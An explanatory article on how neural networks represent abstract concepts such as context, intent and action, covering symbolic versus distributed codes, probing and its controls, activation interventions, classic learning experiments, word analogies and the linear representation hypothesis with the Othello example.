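# How neural networks represent abstract concepts such as context, intent and action

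## Symbols, activation patterns and the tests of what a network represents

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks whose basic training task is to predict the next word of a text. They can answer questions about who did something, why, and in what circumstances, even though nobody wrote an entry for "giving" or "purpose" into them and anyone who inspects a running model finds only numbers.

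Researchers in machine learning, cognitive science and philosophy share the question of how those numbers can stand for an abstract concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognisable from one instance to another. A concept may match a human category such as "a dog" or "words of praise", but it need not have a name in any human language. The question hardly arose in symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s, because programmers wrote the concepts down themselves.

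### A sentence in symbols

Take the sentence "Anna hands Ben the key so that he can open the door". A symbolic program might store it as two expressions:

- give(Anna, Ben, key)
- wants(Anna, open(Ben, door))

Each word here is a symbol, a discrete token whose form does not affect what it means or how it combines with other tokens. The program would run just as well if "p17" replaced "give" everywhere, including in the rules.

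A person chose these predicates, and that choice fixed several aspects of meaning before the program read any text. "Give" has three slots in a fixed order, handing and giving count as the same act, and "so that" expresses a wish of Anna's, although it could have expressed a permission or a plan the two of them share. The program cannot deduce that the key fits the door, so someone has to add fits(key, door). In this system, "give" is no more similar to "lend" than to "sneeze" unless a programmer writes a rule that connects "give" and "lend".

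In exchange, the programmer gets exactness. A rule such as "if give(x, y, z), then has(y, z)" covers every giver, receiver and object, including those that appear in no example. Swapping Anna and Ben as giver and receiver produces a different expression.

### Units, activations and the residual stream

A network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The activations of a layer form a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and every vector the layer could produce is a point in its activation space.

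The dot product of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, so (1, 2) · (3, −1) = 3 − 2 = 1. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. A unit's weighted sum is the dot product of its input and its weights, so it measures how well the input matches the pattern in the weights.

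Most language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts text into words or pieces of words and keeps one vector for each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It begins as a stored vector for the word itself, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with some rescaling left out, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

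$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. The attention part moves information between positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each position separately. In small models the stream has hundreds of dimensions, in large ones tens of thousands, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

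At the word "he" in the example, the stream starts out the same as at any other "he". Attention can then bring in information from "Ben". In models that predict the next word, attention only uses the current and earlier words, so the vector at "hands" cannot contain anything about the door, while the vector at "door" can contain information from the entire sentence. Anyone who claims that a model represents Anna's purpose therefore needs to say at which layer and position.

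### Local and distributed codes

The most obvious way to represent concepts in a network is to give each concept its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation and contrasted it with a less intuitive scheme, distributed representation, in which each concept is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in representing many concepts. Eight units that are either on or off can represent eight concepts in a local code, while a distributed code can use any of their 2⁸ = 256 patterns.

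Distributed patterns are harder to combine than local ones. A local code can represent "key" and "door" together by switching on two units, whereas overlaying two distributed patterns may produce the pattern of a third concept. Real activations take graded values, which leaves more room for distinct patterns, and a network can even store more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly (superposition). Adding patterns also loses track of roles. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sum of the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" is the same whichever animal does the chasing. Recording who fills which role is the problem of binding.

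What a distributed code offers beyond economy is that similar concepts can share units. Suppose four units encode two verbs like this:

- hands = (1, 1, 1, 0)
- lends = (1, 1, 0, 1)

A unit in the next layer is trained to output 1 after "hands", to indicate that the receiver holds the object. Its weights start at zero, and training raises the weights on the active inputs until the output reaches 1, which gives the weights (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0). "Lends" was not used in training, but it activates two of the same three inputs, so it produces an output of ⅓ + ⅓ = ⅔, two-thirds of the trained response. Under a local code, with hands = (1, 0) and lends = (0, 1), the same training leaves the response to "lends" at zero.

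The transfer happens even when it is unwanted. If the lesson had been that the receiver may keep the object, the same ⅔ would be a mistake for "lends". Further training on both verbs corrects this by moving the weights to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6, −0.4), which give 1 for "hands" and 0 for "lends". The lesson now depends mostly on the units that differ between the verbs, rather than on the ones they share. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions and so raises its estimate that gorillas do too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the estimate for gorillas falls back, and the liking becomes tied to the features that only chimpanzees have. Networks with local codes need an added mechanism to generalise at all, such as letting activation spread from one concept's unit to its neighbours. Hinton and colleagues saw distributed codes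 as a way to implement symbolic schemes that also provides generalisation, not as a rival to those schemes.

### Context, intent and action

Context is whatever in the surrounding text or situation affects how to interpret one part of it. Intent is the goal someone pursues in doing something. It includes communicative intent, which is what a speaker is trying to achieve by saying something, whether or not they state it. An action is something an agent does, a type of event together with its participants. For example, handing something over involves a giver, a receiver and an object.

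Context, intent and action are harder cases than "key" or "door". In a photograph of the scene, one patch of pixels shows the key, but no patch corresponds to Anna's purpose. If the sentence ended "so that he can hide it", her purpose would change even though her arm moved in the same way. If it began "Ben had left his key at Anna's house", the same movement would become an act of returning something. Even the word "hands" can be a noun or a verb, and only the words around it show that it is a verb here.

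The experiment in *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) uses pairs of messages that end in identical words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." An earlier clause determines whether the sender wants the work recognised or criticised. A network that distinguishes the two messages at their identical endings must therefore have carried over information from earlier in the text. However, the earlier clauses also use different words, so a test for intent can easily detect the difference in vocabulary instead.

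### Three standards for "the network represents X"

Engineers often call any vector inside a network a "representation", whatever its function. Philosophers usually require more. The claim that a network represents Anna's intent can meet any of three standards.

**The information is present.** The usual measure is mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where the entropy $H(X)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. If Ben is to open something in half of a set of sentences and hide something in the other half, there is one bit of uncertainty about the purpose, and activations that always differ between the halves carry that whole bit. This is a low bar, because the raw text carries it too. A street map of Toronto, to borrow an example from Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, carries information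 about the ink available at the printing works, yet it does not represent the ink, because nothing the traveller does with the map has to do with ink.

One test of whether a network represents a concept is whether a probe, a simple classifier or regression, can be trained to predict the concept from the network's activations. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* shows that a successful probe also establishes that the activations contain information about the concept, because the probe's error gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the two. The actual mutual information can be much higher, and some of the information can be encoded in a form too complex for a simple probe to detect.

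**The network uses the information.** The network's behaviour has to depend on the information in a way that fits the information's content. Yetman observes that someone who soaks up spilled milk with a map of Toronto is using the map, but not what it shows about the streets. Harding also requires that a representation can be wrong. If a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb, this misrepresentation explains the error in a way that the mere presence of information could not.

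### How probes can mislead

To build a probe for whether Anna wants Ben to open something, researchers run many labelled sentences through a network, leave its weights alone and collect the vector $h$ from one layer and position. They then fit a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for sentences with that purpose and near 0 for the rest, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score that counts is the one on sentences the probe never saw in training.

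This probe is linear, so it can only measure how far activations lie along one direction. A probe with its own hidden layers can also learn nonlinear functions. If the activations preserve the input, such a probe can learn any task from them, given enough capacity and examples. A high score may therefore show only that the probe has learned the concept, rather than that the network represents it.

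In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how well probes can score by memorisation. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, using 45 tags, from the representations of ELMo, an earlier language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes of the same design to predict the random tags. Grammatical information doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Adding the hidden layer raised accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points but reduced the probe's selectivity, the gap between the two scores, from 26.0 points to 4.5.

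Control tasks rest on the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe's own learning. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on such a task, even though other tests had ranked it as the design least able to learn a task by itself. Random labels still depend on which word is present, and activations can easily encode the word's identity.

Other controls answer other suspicions:

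- *Shuffled labels.* With long vectors and few examples, a probe will find accidental patterns. Training it again on shuffled labels shows how far luck alone can go. In Kwon's 120 messages luck reached between 0.56 and 0.61, where a coin would give 0.50.
- *Word-count baselines.* A classifier that sees only which words occur, and how often, shows what vocabulary gives away. Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each intent, trained on seven and tested on the eighth. Word counts scored 0.48 there, while a probe on the activations scored 0.74 at layer 6 and 1.00 at layer 24. With prefixes that deliberately leaked the answer, the probe scored 1.00 at every layer, so a perfect score very early in a network is a reason for suspicion.
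- *Position controls.* *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) concerns activations taken from successive points in a model's written reasoning, where earlier points have a higher success rate than later ones. A probe could profit just by telling early from late. One control therefore gives each position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels within a position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled version.

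A probe's failure is no easier to interpret than its success. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%, because the network represented the board relative to the player. Whoever labels the data for a probe is choosing predicates, much as the symbolic programmer did, and a poor choice can hide a concept that the network has.

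### Testing for use

Even a well-controlled probe gives little evidence of whether a network uses the information the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest network with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. In a similar comparison with randomly initialised vectors, accuracy dropped to about 60%.

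To test use, researchers intervene: they change the activations while the network runs and observe what its behaviour does. Barez and colleagues describe three main ways. One is to erase the concept by removing the part of $h$ that lies along the probe's direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With $h$ = (3, 1) and $w$ = (1, 1), this leaves (1, −1), whose dot product with $w$ is zero, so activations no longer differ along the probe's direction. Patching copies activations from one run into another. For example, we can take the part that a probe links to purpose from "so that he can hide it", insert it while the network processes the original sentence, and ask what Ben will do next. If the answer changes from opening to hiding, while the network still answers that Ben holds the key, that is good evidence that the network uses this part. Steering adds a multiple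 of a concept's direction, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is often the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

Kwon's results show that a probe can read a concept from a model that doesn't reliably act on it. In one small model, the probe identified the sender's intent perfectly, yet when senders wanted recognition, the model held back unrequested feedback only 65% of the time. Steering raised that to 98%. The difference of averages at layer 24, where the probe did best, did not work for steering. Kwon searched for a direction that did, and found it with a probe at layer 30.

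Interventions can also mislead. If erasing information changes nothing, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. If steering succeeds, the added vector may have shifted several concepts at once, or changed the output through a mechanism the network does not normally use. A direction that works on one set of sentences may also fail on another.

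## How a network learns concepts that nobody wrote into it

Probes and interventions can show that a network has a concept, but not how it learned the concept. In the earlier example, what the network learned about "hands" also applied to "lends" because their activation patterns overlapped, but a person had chosen those patterns. If every network needed a person to choose its patterns, its concepts would be hand-written, like the predicates of a symbolic program.

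### A network that learned two family trees

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) let a network find its own patterns. The task used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and twelve people each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to output the right person or people. The trees contain 104 facts of this kind, using twelve relationships such as father, wife and nephew.

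Each of the 24 people and twelve relationships had its own input unit. Entering "Colin" switched on Colin's unit and no other person's, so any two people were equally similar at the input. The person units fed a layer of only six units, and the relationship units fed a separate layer of six. A layer of twelve units combined the two groups, and a last layer of six led to 24 output units, one per person. Six units were too few to give each person a separate one, so the network had to encode each person as a pattern of activity across them.

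The weights start at small random values. The training program compares each output $y_j$ with the desired output $d_j$, adds up the error over all the facts and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{facts}}\sum_j (y_j - d_j)^2, \qquad \Delta w = -\varepsilon\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small step size. Back-propagation computes these derivatives with the chain rule, starting at the output layer and working backwards. Hinton's program went through 100 of the 104 facts 1,500 times.

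After training, one of the six person units mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family. No input or output unit stood for any of these properties. The network learned them because they make the facts easier to predict. If a person is old and the relationship links people of the same age, as "has husband" does in these families, the answer must also be old, so one unit that detects this combination helps predict many facts. Most of the person units did not encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as their Italian counterpart, and what the network learned about one family tree carried over to the other.

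None of the six units encoded the person's sex. The relationship alone determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always female, and one of the relationship units encoded the answer's sex. Hinton suspected that the network would have been more likely to encode the person's sex if the relationships had included one like "spouse", where the answer's sex depends on the first person's.

Hinton ran the procedure twice from different random weights. The network got all four held-out facts right in one run and three in the other. The test was very small, with only eight answers, but a method that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have done badly on it, because the person in each held-out question had never appeared with the correct answer during training.

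Hinton still assigned the input units for people and relationships. He had decided that there were 24 people, that the Colin in one fact was the same person as the Colin in another, and that "aunt" was a single relationship. The network only found properties to describe these people and relationships.

### Learning word classes by predicting the next word

The simple recurrent network, introduced by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman in 1990, reads one word at a time and predicts the next. It has no separate slots for people and relationships. Its hidden layer receives the current word and a copy of its own previous activations. Elman used a program to generate 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words, and joined them into one unbroken stream. Each word again had its own input unit, so a word's encoding carried no information about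 its class.

Elman then averaged the hidden activations for each word and grouped the words by how similar their averages were. Verbs separated from nouns, and the nouns split into animate and inanimate, with further groups for humans, animals, food and breakable things. The verbs split by whether they take an object. Averaging over contexts can make words look alike even without learning, so Elman also grouped all the individual occurrences. None fell on another word's branch of the resulting tree.

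In another test, Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", without training the network further. The activations for "zog" were related to those for other words in the same way as the activations for "man" had been. The network had learned nothing about "zog", so this result must have come from the words before it.

The program that wrote the sentences filled in templates such as "human noun, verb of destruction, fragile noun". Elman's network therefore recovered word classes that a person had built into the data, which is easier than finding them in ordinary text.

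The learning rule explains why words with similar uses end up close together. In the simplest kind of model, each word has a stored vector $h$, and the model scores each possible next word $k$ by the dot product of $h$ with an output vector $u_k$. It turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. One training step then moves $h$ by

$$\Delta h = \varepsilon\Big(u_{\text{next}} - \sum_k p_k u_k\Big)$$

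which is the vector of the word that actually came next, minus the average of what the model expected. Suppose only two words can come next, "him" with output vector (1, 0) and "loudly" with (0, 1), and all stored vectors start at zero, so that each continuation has probability ½. Reading "hands him" moves "hands" in the direction (½, −½), and reading "lends him" moves "lends" in exactly the same direction. Reading "sneezes loudly" moves "sneezes" the opposite way. No one has told the model that handing resembles lending, yet the two words receive the same correction. Once their vectors are similar, an adjustment in response to one also improves predictions for the other, an advantage that Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, point out.

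### King, queen and a harder test

Mikolov and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 320 million words of broadcast news and looked at its stored word vectors. They found that the difference between two vectors often captured a relation: "apple" minus "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars". The best-known case is "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which lands near "queen". With invented vectors in two dimensions:

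- king = (4, 3), queen = (4, 1)
- man = (1, 3), woman = (1, 1)

The calculation (4, 3) − (1, 3) + (1, 1) gives (4, 1), which is the vector for "queen". Real vectors never match this well, so the method picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. The cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

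The search leaves out the three words in the question, and this can change the answer. If "woman" were (1, 2), the result would be (4, 2), whose cosine is 0.984 with "king" and 0.976 with "queen". The method would still answer "queen", but only because "king" is excluded.

The largest word vectors that Mikolov and colleagues tested correctly answered 39.6% of 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" Guessing would score a small fraction of a percent. Later word vectors did much better on a different test, the Google analogy set. Lee and colleagues cite a reported accuracy of 75% for GloVe, a method that derives word vectors from counts of which words occur near each other.

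That success depended heavily on the choice of questions. More than half of the Google set's questions about meaning concern countries and their capitals. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a broader test, BATS, with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. Their own GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. A second set of vectors, which they also computed from word counts, scored 77% on capitals and 71% on regular plurals. The same vectors scored 25% on male and female pairs such as "actor" and "actress", and 0% on animals and their shelters. A low score can mean that the vectors lack the relation, or that they contain it in a form that adding and subtracting cannot retrieve.

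The statistics of text offer an explanation for the analogies that do work. Suppose "throne" occurs 20 times as often near "king" as near "man", and also 20 times as often near "queen" as near "woman". Royalty then multiplies the count by 20 for both sexes. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so royalty adds the same amount to both words. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) builds this idea into a model where words have attributes and each attribute affects the surrounding words independently of the others. Linear analogies follow from the model, and they persist despite noise, a thinned-out vocabulary and even the removal of every word pair that illustrates a given relation. By the same reasoning, they should fail where attributes interact. For example, the word for an animal's shelter depends on the animal, and no constant factor turns both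 "fox" into "den" and "bee" into "hive".

### Which distinctions come first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) works out exactly when a deep linear network learns each distinction in its data. A deep linear network has more than one layer of weights but no nonlinear function between the layers. In the paper, the network receives an item and learns to output its properties.

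Take a variation on their example. A canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The two animals move and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this table into independent patterns, each with a strength $s$ that measures how much of the table it accounts for:

| Pattern | Strength $s$ | Learning time, two layers of weights | Learning time, one layer |
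|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 2.1τ | 5.6τ |
| Animals versus plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 3.0τ | 5.2τ |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |

The times follow from how the layers interact. If one pattern has strengths $w_1$ and $w_2$ in the two layers of weights, the output contains it with strength $a = w_1 w_2$. The correction to each layer is proportional to the strength of the other, so when the two are equal

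$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the starting strength and $\tau$ sets the time scale. The curve is S-shaped: almost flat at first, then steep, then flat again at $s$. Starting from a small strength $\epsilon$, it gets within $\epsilon$ of its final value after about

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

The table uses $\epsilon$ = 0.01. The network learns strong patterns first, and in hierarchical data these are the broad distinctions. With a single layer of weights, the factor $1/s$ disappears and the network learns all the patterns at about the same time.

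This order produces temporary errors. When the network has learned the first two patterns but not the third, its output for "can fly" is ½ for both the canary and the salmon. Learning the third pattern raises the canary's output to 1 and lowers the salmon's to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to young children's belief that worms have bones, a belief that no one could have learned from direct experience.

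They also calculated when a category is too weak to learn at all. Suppose $K_o$ of $N_o$ items tend to share $K_f$ of $N_f$ features, which occur with probability $p$ inside the category and $q$ elsewhere. The network picks up the category only if

$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}} > 1$$

If the first fraction equals 1, a group of 40 items that share 40 features, in a set of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, has $C$ ≈ 1.26 and passes. Nobody has to name the category or list its members beforehand.

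The solutions assume small starting weights, small training steps and uncorrelated inputs. Simulations of a nonlinear network showed the same progression from broad to fine. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) relates the same mathematics to predicting the next word, where concepts emerge as the main components of the text's statistics. But in one of its examples, a different weighting of the errors made the network learn all the components at once, so the order depends on the training objective as well as the data.

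### When a concept becomes one direction

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions, so the difference between king and queen should be parallel to the difference between man and woman. A network may distinguish both pairs without this alignment. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derived exact solutions for how the alignment develops during training, a process they call abstraction.

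Split the difference between male and female into a part $S$ that is the same for royals and commoners and a part $X$ that changes sign between them. The two differences are then $S + X$ and $S - X$. If $S$ and $X$ are at right angles, their cosine is

$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert S\rVert^2 - \lVert X\rVert^2}{\lVert S\rVert^2 + \lVert X\rVert^2} = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\lVert X\rVert^2}{\lVert S\rVert^2}$$

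The inputs have a ratio of this kind, $\nu_x$, and so do the targets the network learns to produce, $\nu_y$. For a linear network with one hidden layer, training ends at

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

For example, when $\nu_x$ = 0.4 and $\nu_y$ = 0.1, the final cosine is 0.67. The cosine reaches 1 if either ratio is zero. The ratio for the targets is zero when people supply clean labels for each concept, but the targets in next-word prediction are noisier.

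If the shared part is the stronger one in the data and the weights start very small, the shared part grows first. The cosine then stays close to 1 for a long time before it falls to this value, so a concept's direction can be more consistent in the middle of training than at the end. Extra layers raise the final cosine if the targets are more consistent than the inputs.

These results cover two yes-or-no concepts with a symmetrical layout, and they assume that the output weights adjust almost instantly. Yang and colleagues proved that, in nonlinear networks, two common types of nonlinear function weaken the alignment or at best preserve it. They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, by removing the nonlinear function from one MLP. Alignment improved for all 18 translation concepts tested, such as English to Spanish. The practical benefit was small, with probes gaining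 about one percentage point in accuracy on average.

How often a model encounters a relation also matters. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation they fitted one linear map,

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

from the vector $s$ of the subject, such as "France", in a middle layer to the vector $o$ from which the model produces its answer. They then used the map to edit the subject's vector and checked whether the answer changed as intended, for instance whether the model now gave Miles Davis's instrument as the guitar. For two of the models, they also counted how often subject and object had occurred together in the training sequences.

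The edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, for relations whose pairs had each appeared together often enough in the training data. The threshold was about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training. In the OLMo models, the correlation between co-occurrence and the success of the edits was 0.82.

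The thresholds are averages over whole relations in only three models, and some rarer relations were also linear. Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data to test whether frequency causes linearity, so frequent relations may simply be easier. A model can also answer correctly without a linear map. OLMo-7B gave the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

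### Is the training data already symbolic?

A critic can say that networks trained on human symbols copy concepts instead of forming them. Hinton's network had a unit for each person, Elman's had one for each word, and a language model starts with a fixed vocabulary. People who already had the concepts of royalty and sex wrote the texts in which "king" and "queen" follow a pattern.

Hinton wrote in a footnote that words stand for concepts but indicate very little about how to represent them. For example, "give" and "lend" look no more alike than "give" and "sneeze". A vocabulary identifies which items are the same, but the network has to learn which are similar and in what respect. This answers the objection that someone supplied the internal code, but the statistics of the text still contain human concepts. James McClelland compared the task of Elman's network to learning a language by listening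 to the radio.

There is stronger evidence from networks trained on other kinds of data. The Othello network represents which stones are "mine" and "yours", although the game records list only moves. Those moves are still discrete tokens from a game that people invented, whereas DINOv3, an image network that Meta trained without labels, learned from pixels. When Yang and colleagues showed DINOv3 coloured shapes, the direction that separated one shape from another became more consistent across colours in later layers. They found a similar trend in brain recordings from macaques, which cannot read. The directions for natural versus artificial objects, and for objects with and without limbs, were more consistent in a later visual area than in an earlier one.

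In each of these cases, researchers chose which concept to look for, and the concept was either visible in the image or fixed by the rules of a game. A purpose like Anna's is neither visible nor fixed by rules, and language models learn about purposes from text full of phrases such as "wants to" and "so that", so the critic's point still applies to intent.

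## Concepts as directions in activation space

Word-vector sums such as king − man + woman suggested that a concept might be a direction. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues turned this idea into a general claim, the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues found five papers that used the phrase up to 2022, and 612 by December 2025.

The claim that features are directions can mean that all the features a network uses are directions (the strong form) or that some are (the weak form), as Lewis Smith (2024) pointed out in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. If the strong form is true, every activation vector is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. For example, the vector for "Paris" might be the sum of directions for France, capital cities and art. Sparse autoencoders, which try to find these directions automatically, are based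 on this view.

Representing concepts as directions would make them easy for the next layer to use. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is a dot product, so it can detect a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction.

### Finding, reading and steering along a direction

The usual way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations of two contrasting sets of inputs. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write this difference of means as

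$$v = \frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{x \in D_1} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{x \in D_0} a(x)$$

where $D_1$ contains the inputs with the concept, $D_0$ contains those without it, and $a(x)$ is the activation vector at one layer for the last word of input $x$.

Suppose the concept is that the receiver has to return the object, and a layer has three units with these invented activations:

| Sentence | Activations |
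|---|---|
| Anna lends Ben the key | (3, 1, 2) |
| Anna lends Ben the book | (5, 1, 0) |
| Anna gives Ben the key | (1, 3, 2) |
| Anna gives Ben the book | (3, 3, 0) |

The lending sentences average (4, 1, 1) and the giving sentences (2, 3, 1), so $v$ = (2, −2, 0). The third unit responds to the object, and its contribution cancels because each set contains one key and one book.

We can classify a new sentence by taking the dot product of its activations with $v$. The two averages score 6 and −2, so the natural threshold is their midpoint, 2. A sentence with activations (4, 2, 3) scores 8 − 4 = 4 and is classified as lending. We can also steer the model toward lending by adding $v$ to a sentence's activations. For "Anna gives Ben the key", the result is (1, 3, 2) + (2, −2, 0) = (3, 1, 2), which in this simplified example is exactly the vector for lending the key.

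The direction depends heavily on the choice of sentences. If the only lending sentence were about the key and the only giving sentence about the book, the difference would be (0, −2, 2), a mixture of lending and keys. "Anna lends Ben the book" and "Anna gives Ben the key" would then both score −2, so the score would not distinguish lending from giving. Even with balanced sentences, a difference of means may separate two sets but be useless for steering, as happened with the sender's intent in Kwon's experiment.

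### The Othello network

The choice of concept matters as much as the choice of examples, and the best-known case is a network trained on the game Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white stones on a 64-square board, and a player who traps a row of the opponent's stones turns them over. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the network, a small eight-layer transformer that predicts legal moves. Probes with a hidden layer could recover the colour of each stone from the network's activations, while linear probes did badly. This initially suggested that the network represented the board, but not as directions.

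*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is.

| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
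| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game is 61.8% accurate, so the linear probe for colours was initially barely better than this baseline.

Algebra explains the gap between the linear probe and the probe with a hidden layer. Let $m$ be +1 if a stone belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A stone is black when $m$ and $t$ have the same sign. A linear probe computes $am + bt + c$. Its scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to $2c$, and so do its scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). It therefore cannot give positive scores to both black cases and negative scores to both white ones. A probe with a hidden layer can combine $m$ and $t$ nonlinearly, which is how it recovered the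 colours.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, they flipped a stone by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for its square at every layer, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. However, the network also has another way to find legal moves besides using the board. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. Edits in this part of the game still worked, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

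In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello and found that the models also learned the layout of the board.

A person looking at the board would naturally think in terms of black and white, but "mine" and "yours" are more useful for a network that always has to find the next player's moves, because the same rule then works for both players. Nanda and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary network that calculates gravity. Because the force depends on the square of the distance, the network might store the squared distance along a direction. A researcher looking for distance would then call the representation nonlinear, even though it is linear in squared distance.

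### What could refute the hypothesis

If a linear probe fails, one can always reply that the researcher named the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues think this is a serious problem for the weak form of the hypothesis. Because the weak form covers only "some" features, any counterexample can be dismissed as not being one of them, and each new model has a new activation space to check. The strong form is easier to refute. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular representations of the days of the week, which are evidence against it.

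Lee and colleagues propose to replace the general hypothesis with separate claims, each of which names a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset. A feature $y(x)$ is linearly represented there if some $W$ and $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\text{loss}(W h(x) + b,\; y(x))\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an error rate fixed in advance. With $\varepsilon$ set at 2%, the claim holds for "mine" and "yours" at layer 4 of the Othello network and fails for black and white at the same place. Whether the network uses the feature is a second claim, which needs an intervention.

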